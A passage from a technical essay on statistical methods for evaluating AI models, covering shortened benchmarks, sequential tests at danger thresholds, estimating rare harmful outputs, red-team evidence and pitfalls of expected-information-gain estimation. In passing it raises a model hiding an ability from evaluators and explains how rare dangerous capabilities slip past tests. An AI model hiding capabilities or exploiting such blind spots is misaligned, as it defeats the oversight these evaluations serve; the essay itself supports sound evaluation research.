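Spagliardi and colleagues also build fixed short tests for use on every model, leaving out questions whose variance across models is 0.01 or less. If one model in a set of 77 responds differently from the rest, the variance is about 0.013, so the cut-off removes only questions on which every model responded alike. Those questions can't help with ranking, but they include any harmful request that every current model fulfils, and any that every current model refuses but a future one might fulfil.

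Spagliardi and colleagues also discard severity by converting graded judgments to safe or unsafe, so a slightly improper answer counts the same as detailed help with a serious crime. They acknowledge this loss, and also that safety may not be a single trait, since a model can resist direct requests and still be vulnerable to hidden instructions.

### Why a rare dangerous capability could go unnoticed

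These methods estimate a model's general ability, average accuracy or rank, and a rare dangerous capability may hardly affect any of them. Suppose five questions in a benchmark of 1,000 require a dangerous skill, and a new model is the first to solve them. Solving them raises its accuracy by half a percentage point. That is within a margin of ±2.5 points, so an estimate can be excellent by the standards of these studies and still miss the change.

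Calibration makes this problem worse, because no earlier model has solved the five questions. Truong and colleagues remove questions with identical responses from all models before fitting. Krumdick and colleagues do the same, then predict that a new model will respond as all the earlier ones did. This prediction is usually right, but it will be wrong for the first model that acquires the skill. Hofmann and colleagues point out that all questions no calibration model solved get effectively the same maximum difficulty. An adaptive test would soon give these questions to a model that is generally stronger than its predecessors, but not to an average model with one unusual skill.

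Selecting questions by discrimination has a similar weakness because it will tend to avoid sound questions about skills unrelated to general ability, as well as mislabelled ones. Hofmann and colleagues found that a random test of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.01 for an adaptive test. Mislabelled questions tend to have low discrimination because strong models do no better on them than weak ones. A sound question about an unrelated skill would have low discrimination for the same reason.

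If dangerous capabilities rise with general ability, a short test of general ability helps to decide which models need a full assessment. Evaluators can also use the resources saved by short tests to run more trials where successes are rare, as Pilditch suggests, or to cover a wider range of benchmarks, as Spagliardi and colleagues propose. But the studies measured how well a short test reproduces the result of a long one, not how often either test detects a capability that few or no earlier models had.

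### Selecting questions at a cut-off

Item response theory also applies to the classification tests that Thompson describes, which are used to decide whether a test-taker's ability exceeds a cut-off. These tests usually select questions by their Fisher information at the cut-off instead of at the current ability estimate. *Modern Sequential Analysis and its Applications to Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2011) explains that they also need a rule for when to stop and classify the test-taker.

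For example, suppose the danger threshold is an ability of 3 and a model's current estimated ability is 0. An evaluator can choose between easy questions of difficulty 0 and hard questions of difficulty 3, all with a discrimination of 1.

| | Success rate at ability 0 | Information at ability 0 | Information at the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 50% | 0.25 | 0.045 |
| Hard question | 5% | 0.045 | 0.25 |

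A standard adaptive test would ask the easy question, and a classification test would ask the hard one.

To decide when to stop, the evaluator can use the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It compares two abilities on either side of the cut-off, say 2 and 4. Each correct answer to a hard question multiplies the odds in favour of 4 by e, about 2.7, and each wrong answer divides them by e. To keep both error rates at about 5%, the evaluator stops when the odds have shifted by a factor of at least 19, which happens when right answers outnumber wrong ones by three, or the reverse.

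A model whose ability is exactly 2 or 4 then needs about six hard questions on average. With easy questions, Wald's approximation gives about 20 for a model at 2 and 36 for a model at 4. The model at 0 needs only three or four hard questions. These reveal little about its exact ability, which the evaluator no longer needs to know.

This procedure also lets the evaluator account for the stakes, which EIG does not. An evaluator who wants at most a 0.1% chance of clearing a model at 4 can require wrong answers to outnumber right ones by seven before stopping. A model at 2 would then need about 14 questions on average instead of six.

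Choosing questions at the cut-off matters most when a model is far from it. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) compares the two ways of choosing questions on a US eighth-grade science assessment. At ability levels right next to a cut-off, both lead to the same optimal choice. Unlike school exams, AI evaluations don't have to end in a pass or a fail. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of methods for shortening benchmarks, notes that a staged test can escalate a case or abstain. A model that remains near the cut-off after a fixed number of questions could go on to a more expensive assessment.

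To calibrate a question near a danger threshold, evaluators need test-takers who sometimes solve it, but no model can fill that role if none has yet shown the capability. Human experts could stand in, although people and models often find different things hard. Truong and colleagues train a system to predict a question's difficulty from its text, but they train it on questions that some existing models answer correctly and others do not.

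The small number of questions in the example also depends on the logistic curve. If a model hides an ability or shows it in one attempt out of a hundred, three wrong answers are weak evidence that it lacks the ability, and the evaluator would need many repeated attempts.

Even with perfect calibration, the method only chooses among questions about one capability. O and R have separate scales and cut-offs. Fisher information at R's cut-off can identify the best question about R, but an evaluator who can run only one test still has to decide whether to ask about R at all.

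## What makes a capability rare, and how trials reveal it

In the two-test example, R is rare because the evaluator gives it a probability of only 1%. A capability can also be rare because a model that has it seldom succeeds at it, or because the situation that calls for it seldom arises. A rule for choosing tests can handle one kind of rarity well and another badly.

### Three kinds of rarity

A capability is improbable if the evaluator doubts that the model has it. For example, an evaluator might think there is a 1% chance that a new model can design a dangerous virus that works. If the model can do this, it may succeed on nearly every attempt, in which case a single good test would be enough to find out.

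A model can have a capability but seldom show it, because it succeeds in only a small fraction of attempts. For example, a model might break into a well-defended network once in 1,000 attempts because a dozen steps must all go right. An evaluator who has seen one success knows that the model has the capability, but may see the next several hundred attempts fail.

A capability is seldom called for if few users create the situation that would bring it out. For example, a model might reliably explain how to disable a power station's safety system, but only one user in ten million might ask. Someone reading a sample of ordinary conversations would almost certainly miss this capability, while a tester could find it by asking once.

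EIG is low for an error-free test of a capability the model is unlikely to have, however severe the harm it could cause. It is also low for a short test of a capability the model seldom shows, but here the low score is right, because the test will probably miss the capability. EIG isn't lowered when a capability is seldom called for, since the tester creates the situation that calls for it. Measuring the failure rate over ordinary conversations involves no prior, so it doesn't discount a capability for being improbable, but it misses nearly every capability that is seldom called for.

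An evaluator who calculates a low EIG therefore needs to know the cause. If the capability is improbable, its severity may justify the test anyway. If the test is weak, the evaluator should look for a stronger one.

### What a run of failures shows

Suppose a model with R succeeds in 0.1% of attempts, a model without R never succeeds, and the attempts are independent. The chance that a model with R succeeds at least once in n attempts is

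$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^n.$$

For 100 attempts this is 9.5%. If all 100 fail, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{has R} \mid \text{no success}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.905}{0.01 \times 0.905 + 0.99} \approx 0.0091.$$

The evaluator's belief in R has moved only from 1.00% to 0.91%. The EIG of this test is about 0.006 bits, compared with 0.081 bits for the error-free test. More attempts close the gap slowly:

| Attempts | Chance of a success if the model has R | Probability of R after no success | EIG (bits) |
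|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.91% | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37% | 0.046 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.05% | 0.075 |
| Error-free test | 100% | 0% | 0.081 |

Better elicitation can make many of these attempts unnecessary. If testers improve the model's tools until it succeeds in 1% of attempts, 100 attempts become as informative as 1,000 were before. A weak test can also make a probable capability less informative to test than a rare one. If a model with O succeeded in only 0.1% of attempts, 100 attempts at O would provide 0.049 bits of expected information, less than an error-free test for R.

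Evaluators seldom know the success rate in advance. Suppose a model with R is equally likely to succeed in 10% of attempts or in 0.01%. After 100 failures, the probability of R falls to 0.50%, because the failures nearly rule out the higher rate. Another 900 failures lower it only to 0.45%. The evaluator would then learn more from a new elicitation method than from further attempts of the same kind.

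One way to deal with unknown success rates is to estimate how they vary across many problems. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) fits a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities, to the counts of attempts and successes on each problem. It then uses the fitted curve to predict pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. But if no attempt has succeeded on any problem, the prediction depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

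An evaluator can also put an upper bound on the success rate without using a prior. If the true rate is p, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/n, known as the rule of three. After 0 successes in 300 attempts, the bound is about 1%. Medical researchers use the rule for complications that have not yet occurred. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with the warning that zero observed events do not mean zero risk. A 1% bound is ten times the success rate assumed for R, so 300 failures do little to rule out that rate. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures in a row.

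### When a clean result is strong evidence

The absence of failures can still be good evidence about common harms. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares the hypothesis that a model has a given harm rate with the hypothesis that it has half that rate. It measures the strength of a result in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the result's probabilities under the two hypotheses. Unlike EIG, this measure describes a single observed result.

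On a benchmark of 520 prompts, a clean result gives 3.8 bits of evidence for the lower rate if the higher rate is 1%, but only 0.04 bits if it is 0.01%. When the higher rate is 0.01%, a single harmful response would give 0.96 bits of evidence for that rate, about 26 times as much as a clean result gives. When the higher rate is 1%, a single harmful response would favour the lower rate, because we would expect about five at the higher rate.

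Larger benchmarks help only up to a point. Kaur calculates that, with a limit of 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds of the higher rate if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. She recommends that developers rely on other kinds of evidence for harms that rare.

Her calculation also shows why skilled testers are valuable. Suppose a testing campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then provides 3.2 bits of evidence, which would take about 4,400 prompts to gather at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the campaign succeeds equally often against both kinds of model, its failure provides no evidence. These percentages are illustrative, and measuring them for a real campaign would require models already known to be safe or unsafe.

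Kaur goes too far in arguing that a clean result is almost worthless, whatever the number of attempts, when the question is whether a model can produce an output at all. That is true if the success rate could be arbitrarily small. But if the evaluator can assume a minimum of 0.1%, 3,000 failures make R about twenty times less probable. Such a minimum is reasonable when each attempt is expensive, since an attacker gains little from a capability that takes millions of attempts to use.

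### Estimating rare outputs with fewer attempts

A model can look much less safe when it is sampled repeatedly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one response per request, always choosing the most likely next token, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

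These are mostly failures of safety training, not demonstrations of difficult skills, but the statistics are the same. To avoid drawing 10,000 responses each time, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful responses more common and draw k responses from this unsafe version. Then they correct for the alteration:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

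Here p and q are the probabilities of response xᵢ under the original and unsafe versions, and h is 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if not. For example, if 20% of the unsafe version's responses are harmful, and the original is on average 2,000 times less likely to give them, the estimate is 0.2/2,000, or 1 in 10,000.

The method matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. About 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights and an automated judge that can recognise harmful responses.

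Applying importance sampling to R would be harder, because steering a model away from refusals makes it more willing without making it more able. The evaluator would need an altered version of the model that succeeds more often, and in ways that the original could also succeed.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) draws all text from the original model instead of the altered version. The method pauses at intervals and sorts the partial responses into groups by how promising they look. Promising groups get more continuations, and each response carries a weight that corrects for this. Suppose 2 of 100 equally weighted partial responses look promising, and the evaluator replaces them with 50 copies. The copies share the original total weight of 0.02, so each has a weight of 0.0004. If 5 of them end in the rare event, and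 no other response does, the estimated probability is 0.002.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average for any grouping of the responses, although poor grouping makes it noisier. Good grouping depends on early signs of success. A long hacking task may have some, such as gaining initial access to the network, but a capability that depends on one sudden insight may not.

A low success rate for one wording of a request may also be a poor guide to the rate for other wordings. When Angell and colleagues reworded a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability of a harmful response from Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.0002 to 0.45. The behaviour had seemed rare because the original wording was a poor way to elicit it.

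### Rare inputs and large deployments

A behaviour can be nearly certain on a few unusual inputs and absent everywhere else. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates the chance that a random input makes a small language model produce a particular token, where that chance is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Earlier methods that search for such inputs often find none and return an estimate of zero.

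Parulekar and Liu instead break a rare event into a series of more common ones. If each of six steps has a 10% chance given the step before, the chance of all six is one in a million, but each step is easy to measure. They apply this to the model's internal activations, using a fitted approximation of how those activations vary. Errors in that approximation can bias the result.

The new method usually did better when overestimates and underestimates were about equally bad, but an older method that tends to overestimate did better when underestimates were much worse. The stakes can therefore affect how an evaluator estimates a probability, as well as which test they run. An evaluator worried about catastrophe might prefer the older method even though it is less accurate.

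Scale makes rare behaviour matter in practice. As Liu and colleagues point out, ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, so a behaviour with a chance of one in a million per message would occur thousands of times daily. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such behaviour from a much smaller test. For each test query, they estimate the elicitation probability p, the chance that a random response shows the behaviour. They then convert it to a score:

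$$\psi = -\log(-\log p).$$

They assume, with support from extreme value theory, that the highest score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the size of the deployment. For example, if the worst query in the test has an elicitation probability of 0.06%, its score is about −2. If the highest score rises by 0.2 for every tenfold increase in queries, a deployment 1,000 times larger should contain a query with a score of about −1.4, which is an elicitation probability of about 1.7%.

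Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

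Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. They also rely on the assumption that deployment queries resemble the test queries. That assumption would fail if an attacker adapted to the model or a new tool greatly improved the model's performance.

### Choosing which prompts to repeat

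Evaluators who can't repeat every prompt thousands of times could prioritize the prompts most likely to reveal a failure. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tested this on the 5,694 prompts of AIR-Bench. They drew five responses per prompt from each of two models, then 150 more per prompt in a separate run. A hidden failure is a prompt with no unsafe response in the first run and at least one in the second.

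| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, first run | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses, second run | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with no failure in the first run | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Hidden failures among them | 790 | 214 |
| Share of hidden failures in the top-ranked 10% | 25.4% | 18.7% |

Five responses per prompt were enough to estimate the overall rate of unsafe responses, but they missed about half of the prompts on which Qwen could fail. An evaluator whose only criterion was an accurate average would have no reason to sample more responses.

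To rank the remaining prompts, Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier on the results of the first run, using each prompt's wording and a numerical summary of its meaning. They used no results from the second run for training, and they scored each prompt with a classifier that had not been trained on others with the same intent. Among Qwen's top-ranked 10%, 41% were hidden failures, compared with 16% of all the remaining prompts. For Gemma, the figures were 7.1% and 3.8%. Ranking prompts only by their similarity to known failures did nearly as well.

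The automated judge is a weak point. It agreed with a human reader on 80% of 200 responses. If it wrongly flags even one of a safe prompt's 150 responses, that prompt can appear to have a hidden failure. A judge that wrongly flagged 0.1% of safe responses would flag about 14% of safe prompts at least once.

The ranking clearly beat random choice, but most hidden failures still lay outside the top 10%. It also relies on similarity to prompts that have already failed. This helps find more cases of a known weakness, but the prompts that reveal a new capability such as R may not resemble any of those earlier failures. Broadwater and Broadwater warn that a low score does not show that a prompt is safe.

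### Separating consequence from failure rate

That ranking gives a hidden failure that produces a slightly rude answer the same weight as one that produces a weapon design. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) describe each test scenario with a fixed impact score, which the evaluator sets before any trial, and a failure rate, which the evaluator learns from the trials.

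Their example is an AI agent that handles airline bookings. A failure has an impact score of 5 if the task involves an irreversible action, 4 if it changes a booking and involves payment or confirmation, 3 for other changes, and 1 if the agent only looks something up. The method, Thompson sampling, keeps a probability distribution over each scenario's failure rate. Before each trial, it draws a random failure rate from each distribution, multiplies it by the impact score and picks the scenario with the highest product. Scenarios with few trials have wide distributions, so they are sometimes drawn high and tested again. In the full version, features such as whether a task involves payment also help predict failure rates in untested scenarios.

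Maji and Ghose Chowdhury replayed 824 recorded trials of 70 scenarios. With a budget of 50 trials, the full method found 86.1% of the impact-weighted failures that perfect foresight would have found, compared with 24.9% for spreading trials evenly. A rule that used failure rates but ignored impact found 66.5%. A simple rule that multiplied impact by the observed failure rate, with occasional random choices, found 82.1%. Most of the gain over spreading trials evenly therefore came from using failure rates and impact, not from the full method's more elaborate sampling.

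Although the method is designed for rare failures, about two in five trials in this collection failed. The score also rises each time the same scenario fails again, whereas an evaluator who has seen R once learns little from seeing it again. The experiment supports considering consequences when choosing trials, but it is weak evidence about how well the method finds a capability that appears once in 1,000 attempts.

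For the error-free tests in the two-test example, the same kind of product equals the expected harm, which is 10 for R and 5 for O, so the test for R comes first. If the test for R consists of 100 attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success, its product falls to 0.95 and the order reverses. A rule that includes severity can correct for R's low prior, but not for a test that would probably miss R.

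### Directing experiments at extreme outputs

Engineers have developed another approach for slow simulations and experiments that occasionally produce extreme results. For example, an engineer may know how likely different wave conditions are and want to find the probabilities of the loads that waves put on a structure. After a few runs, the engineer fits a statistical model that predicts the load under any wave conditions and gives a variance to measure the prediction's uncertainty. The engineer then uses this model to choose the next run.

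Ordinary criteria for choosing which inputs to try can miss extreme outputs. *Output-weighted optimal sampling for Bayesian regression and rare event statistics* (Sapsis, 2019) shows that in linear regression with known noise, the variance of the prediction depends on which inputs the engineer has tried, not on the outputs they produced. A criterion that reduces the average variance therefore gives no extra weight to conditions that produced a dangerous load. A common approximation to the mutual information between inputs and output has almost the same defect. In one of the paper's examples, the output is 0.1x₁ − 0.5x₂ and the two inputs vary equally. The second input has five times the effect of the first, but these criteria treat both alike.

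Sapsis multiplies the variance at each input x by a weight,

$$w(x) = \frac{p_x(x)}{p_y(\hat{y}(x))},$$

where the numerator is the probability density of the input and the denominator is the density of its predicted output. If two inputs are equally likely, but one has a predicted output with a density of 0.4 and the other an extreme one with a density of 0.004, the second gets 100 times the weight.

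The denominator comes from replacing the KL divergence between two estimates of the output's distribution, one from the model's predictions and one from those predictions shifted by their uncertainty. The KL divergence multiplies each difference in log density by the density itself, so a large disagreement about a rare output adds little to the total. Sapsis removes that factor and uses only the difference in log densities. A weighting by probability similar to the one in the KL divergence keeps the EIG of the test for R low.

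*Output-Weighted Optimal Sampling for Bayesian Experimental Design and Uncertainty Quantification* (Blanchard and Sapsis, 2020) extends the method to more flexible statistical models and tests it on a simulated oscillator under random forcing, where the largest responses come from improbable inputs. A criterion that weighted inputs only by their probability sampled near the centre of the input space for all 60 runs and missed the extremes. The output-weighted criteria sampled a band that included the extremes and predicted the output's distribution more accurately. However, accuracy was measured by differences in log density, which the output-weighted method was designed to reduce, so the measure favoured that method. *Discovering and forecasting extreme events via active learning in neural operators* (2022) applies the same weights to neural networks.

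An evaluator could use such weights to choose tasks for an AI model, but only if the statistical model already predicts extreme outputs for some tasks. If results on easier tasks show no sign of a capability, the weights can't guide the evaluator towards it. The weights also depend on an output's rarity, not its harm, so a harmless output gets as much weight as an equally rare catastrophe. The evaluator would have to choose an output, such as expected damage, whose rare values are also the severe ones.

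## Support mismatch, missed samples and unstable estimates

The test for R ranked far below the test for O in an exact calculation, so estimation error did not cause the low rank. Some critics of EIG are more concerned with problems where an exact calculation is impossible. Wu, Liang and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Expected Information Gain*, argue that the KL divergence is fragile because it can become infinite and because a few rare samples can greatly change estimates of it. They recommend integral probability metrics, which compare distributions by differences in average values instead of ratios of probabilities. These problems are real, but none of them explains R's low rank.

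### When the KL divergence is infinite

The support of a probability distribution is the set of possibilities to which it gives positive probability. The KL divergence of P from Q divides P's probabilities by Q's, so it is infinite if P gives positive probability to anything outside Q's support. A finite divergence therefore requires P to be absolutely continuous with respect to Q, meaning that every event with zero probability under Q also has zero probability under P.

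The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. If an error-free test for R comes back negative, the probability of R falls from 0.01 to 0. The divergence of the posterior from the prior is only 0.014 bits, as before, but the divergence of the prior from the posterior is infinite, because R has positive probability under the prior and zero under the posterior.

EIG uses the first order. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a state is its prior probability multiplied by p(y | θ)/p(y). A state that starts at zero therefore stays at zero, and exact EIG is always finite when the evaluator has a finite list of states. The ratio of posterior to prior also can't exceed one over the prior, so a positive result for R provides at most log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits.

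Continuous quantities are an exception. If an evaluator describes ability as a continuous number, the prior gives zero probability to any exact value. A test that measured ability with no error would put the whole posterior on one such value, so its EIG would be infinite. Allowing for some noise, or dividing the scale into levels, removes the problem.

A prior of exactly zero has no such remedy. An evaluator who gives R no chance must treat every positive result as a false alarm, and will calculate that a test for R can't change their beliefs. Replacing EIG with any integral probability metric or with value of information doesn't help, because all of these are zero when the evaluator's beliefs can't change.

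### How approximations create a mismatch

When evaluators can't calculate a posterior exactly, they approximate parts of the calculation, and the approximation may not have the same support as the original.

Replacing a continuous prior with a set of random samples is common. Wu and colleagues point out that the KL divergence between the two is undefined, because the samples put all their probability on a few points that each have zero probability under the prior. The evaluator can avoid that comparison by using the same points for the prior and the posterior and changing only their weights. If the prior weights 1,000 points equally, the KL divergence from it to any posterior on those points is at most about 10 bits.

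Another is a surrogate likelihood, which replaces a slow simulation with something faster to compute, such as a neural network that predicts test results. Wu and colleagues warn that the KL divergence becomes very large if the surrogate gives almost no probability to a result that the full simulation produces fairly often. This is true of the divergence between the two likelihoods, but EIG may hardly change. Suppose a test always detects R and gives a false positive for one in 1,000 models without it, and the surrogate sets that false-positive rate to zero. For models without R, the divergence of the true likelihood from the surrogate is infinite, but the test's EIG is 0.081 bits with the surrogate and 0.076 with the true rate. The evaluator would get an infinite value only by simulating results with the true rate and then scoring them with the surrogate.

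*Stability estimates for the expected utility in Bayesian optimal experimental design* gives a more general reason for confidence. It proves that if a surrogate is close to the true likelihood in KL divergence, the error in EIG is at most proportional to the square root of that divergence. Reducing the divergence by a factor of 100 therefore reduces the error bound by a factor of 10. Under some technical conditions, the bound holds for all designs at once, and as surrogates get closer to the true likelihood, the best designs under those surrogates converge to a truly optimal one. The theorem is compatible with Wu and colleagues' concerns because its assumptions exclude the surrogates that worry them, and it means that an evaluator with a good surrogate needn't abandon EIG.

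### A fitted curve that reverses the ranking

A third shortcut is to fit a simple curve to the posterior, but Wu and colleagues show that this can fail badly. Their benchmark has 32 unknown numbers, each near either +μ or −μ, in four groups with μ equal to 4, 2, 1 and 0.1. A test measures the squares of eight of these numbers with some noise, so it can reveal their size but never their sign. Measurements are more informative when μ is larger, because squaring then magnifies the variation around ±μ.

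Wu and colleagues estimated EIG with a standard lower bound, which adds the entropy of the prior to the average log density of the true values under a fitted posterior. The bound is close to the true EIG only if the fit is good. They used a single Gaussian as the fitted posterior. The figures are in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

| What the test measures | Exact EIG | Estimate from one bell curve |
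|---|---|---|
| Eight unknowns with μ = 4 | 21.09 | −13.91 |
| Eight unknowns with μ = 2 | 15.53 | −8.27 |
| Four with μ = 4 and four with μ = 0.1 | 11.61 | −6.34 |
| Eight unknowns with μ = 1 | 10.00 | −2.53 |
| Eight unknowns with μ = 0.1 | 2.12 | 1.23 |

The estimates rank the five tests in the reverse of their true order. When μ is 4, the posterior has peaks near 4 and −4. The best single bell curve is centred at zero, where the unknown almost never lies, and has a standard deviation of about 4. It gives the true value a much lower density than the prior did, so the bound is about −1.7 nats per measurement, although the true gain is 2.6. The fit worsens as the peaks move apart, and the most informative tests have the peaks that are furthest apart.

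The error comes from using a single bell curve, not from EIG itself. Two bell curves would have fitted the two peaks, and the evaluator can tell that something is wrong because the estimate is negative, which EIG can't be. Wu and colleagues contrast this failure with a neural network that estimates the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn the prior into the posterior. This distance is related to the integral probability metrics but isn't one of them. The network ranked all five tests correctly by that distance, though its estimate for the mixed test was 28% too low. But a neural network is far more flexible than one bell curve, so the comparison is weak evidence about which criterion is easier to estimate.

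An evaluator's beliefs about a model's ability are likely to have two peaks. After a mediocre score, for example, the evaluator may think that the model either lacks the ability or is hiding it. A single bell curve covering both possibilities would put much of its probability on a middling level of ability, which is unlikely under either explanation.

### Nested Monte Carlo

When EIG has no convenient formula, the usual way to estimate it is nested Monte Carlo, which runs one simulation inside another. It works as follows:

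1. Draw a state θᵢ from the prior, and simulate a test result yᵢ for a model in that state.
2. Calculate p(yᵢ | θᵢ), the probability of that result given the state that produced it.
3. Draw M more states from the prior and average the probabilities that they give to yᵢ. This inner average estimates p(yᵢ), the overall probability of the result.
4. Divide the second step's figure by the third's and take the logarithm.
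5. Repeat all this N times and average the logarithms.

As a formula, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{EIG}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log p(y_i \mid \theta_i) - \log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} p(y_i \mid \theta_{ij})\right)\right].$$

The inner average is correct on average, but its logarithm is too low on average. Suppose the true probability of a result is 0.5, and the inner average is equally likely to come out as 0.25 or 0.75. The mean of the two base-2 logarithms is −1.21, whereas the logarithm of 0.5 is −1. The formula subtracts this term, so it overstates the gain by 0.21 bits. More repetitions of the outer loop don't remove this error. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues, 2017) shows that if M stays fixed while N grows, the estimate converges to the wrong value.

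The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/M and the variance roughly in proportion to 1/N, so the evaluator has to increase both. It is most efficient to increase M in proportion to the square root of N. Even then, halving the typical error takes about eight times as much computation, versus four times for an ordinary average.

The bias also differs between tests, which matters more for ranking than its size. Huan and colleagues reproduce an example with four unknowns in which the bias is largest where the posterior is most concentrated, and hides the location of the best design. An evaluator could therefore choose the wrong test even after running enough simulations to make the random error negligible.

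In problems with many unknowns, the error can be enormous. Wu and colleagues applied plain nested Monte Carlo, with 64 outer draws and 512 inner draws per outer draw, to a problem with 64 unknowns and little noise. The best of three designs had an exact EIG of 262 nats, but the estimate was about 134,000. The posterior is so narrow that none of the 512 draws from the prior falls near it, which makes the inner average far too small and the estimate far too large. The best design still had the highest estimate, because the other two had smaller exact values and their relative errors were no larger.

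The plain estimator is the weakest implementation of EIG, so it is a poor basis for judging EIG. Statisticians have developed several improvements. The importance sampling that Angell and colleagues used for rare responses also works here, with the inner draws made where the posterior is likely to be. Multilevel methods combine estimates with different numbers of inner draws so that their errors largely cancel. This restores the ordinary rate of convergence, and the review by Rainforth and colleagues describes an unbiased version. *Median randomized quasi-Monte Carlo for nested integration* (2026) replaces the independent random draws in both loops with more evenly spread points, and adds importance sampling for EIG.

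### States that the samples miss

Rare states cause trouble even for a good estimator if it relies on draws from the prior. *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) gives the general rule: the number of draws needed to see a rare event once grows as one over its probability. If a state has a prior probability of 0.0001, the chance that 1,000 draws all miss it is

$$0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.905.$$

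In about nine runs out of ten, then, the simulated prior gives the state zero probability, so an error-free test for it appears to have an EIG of zero. In most of the other runs, one draw lands on the state. The simulated prior is then 0.001, ten times too high, and the apparent EIG is 0.011 bits instead of the true 0.0015.

An integral probability metric calculated from the same draws has the same problem. In the same nine runs out of ten, the state appears in neither the simulated prior nor the simulated posterior, so the two don't differ and the metric is zero, however severe the capability is. In most of the remaining runs, the estimate is too high.

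The plain nested estimator can also return an infinite estimate. Suppose an evaluator uses it on the error-free test for R, with 1,000 outer draws and 100 inner draws for each. About ten outer draws will land on R and produce a positive result. For each of these, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 inner draws lands on R, which makes the inner average zero and the logarithm of the ratio infinite. This happens at least once in about 97% of runs. The exact answer is 0.081 bits, so the support mismatch comes entirely from sampling.

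A simple way to prevent this is to use the same draws for both loops. The inner average then always includes the state that produced the result, so it can't be zero. Shen and Huan (2026) do this in *Mean-Variance Risk-Aware Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models*, mainly to run fewer computationally intensive simulations. Reusing draws adds some bias, which they describe as typically small.

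A better way to handle rare states is to sample them on purpose. The evaluator could take 500 of the 1,000 draws from the state with a prior of 0.0001 and give each a weight of 0.0002 relative to an ordinary draw from the prior. The other 500 draws would each have a weight of almost 2. The state would then appear in every run, with the correct total probability. The same correction works for EIG and for an integral probability metric, and it is also needed when estimating the value of information. *The Last Expectation* (2026) studies importance sampling, stratified sampling (taking a set number of draws from each group) and similar methods for averaging the value of information over possible measurements.

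This works because the evaluator wrote the prior and knows where the rare state is. Someone who has only the samples faces a harder limit. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that N samples will miss an event of probability 1/N at least a quarter of the time, and about 37% of the time when N is large. They use this to show that no method can guarantee from N samples, with high confidence and for every distribution, that a KL divergence is larger than about ln N.

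Their argument compares two possible versions of Q. One is the original, and the other takes a fraction 1/N of its mass from P. For the second version, the KL divergence of P from Q is at most ln N, because Q gives every outcome at least 1/N of the probability that P gives it. At least a quarter of the time, none of the N samples comes from the added mass, and the samples can't distinguish the two versions. A method that has to be reliable for both versions therefore can't guarantee a KL divergence above ln N for either. With 1,000 samples, the limit is 6.9 nats, or about 10 bits. This is a serious obstacle in machine learning, where researchers sometimes try to measure hundreds of bits, but a single pass-or-fail test never has an EIG above 1 bit.

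### Oversensitivity to rare draws

Wu and colleagues designed another experiment to show how rare samples can dominate an estimate of the KL divergence. They took a standard normal distribution, Q, and made a second distribution, P, by moving 1% of Q's mass to a narrow peak at 10. The exact KL divergence of P from Q is about 0.46 nats. Points near 10 are so improbable under Q that the log ratio of P to Q averages about 47 nats there, so the moved 1% contributes about 0.47 nats. The other 99% contributes about −0.01.

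A sample of 1,000 points from P contains about ten from the peak, give or take three. Even with both distributions known exactly, a sample with seven such points would give a KL divergence estimate of 0.32 nats, and one with thirteen would give 0.60. In the experiment, the estimate rose almost linearly with the number of rare points.

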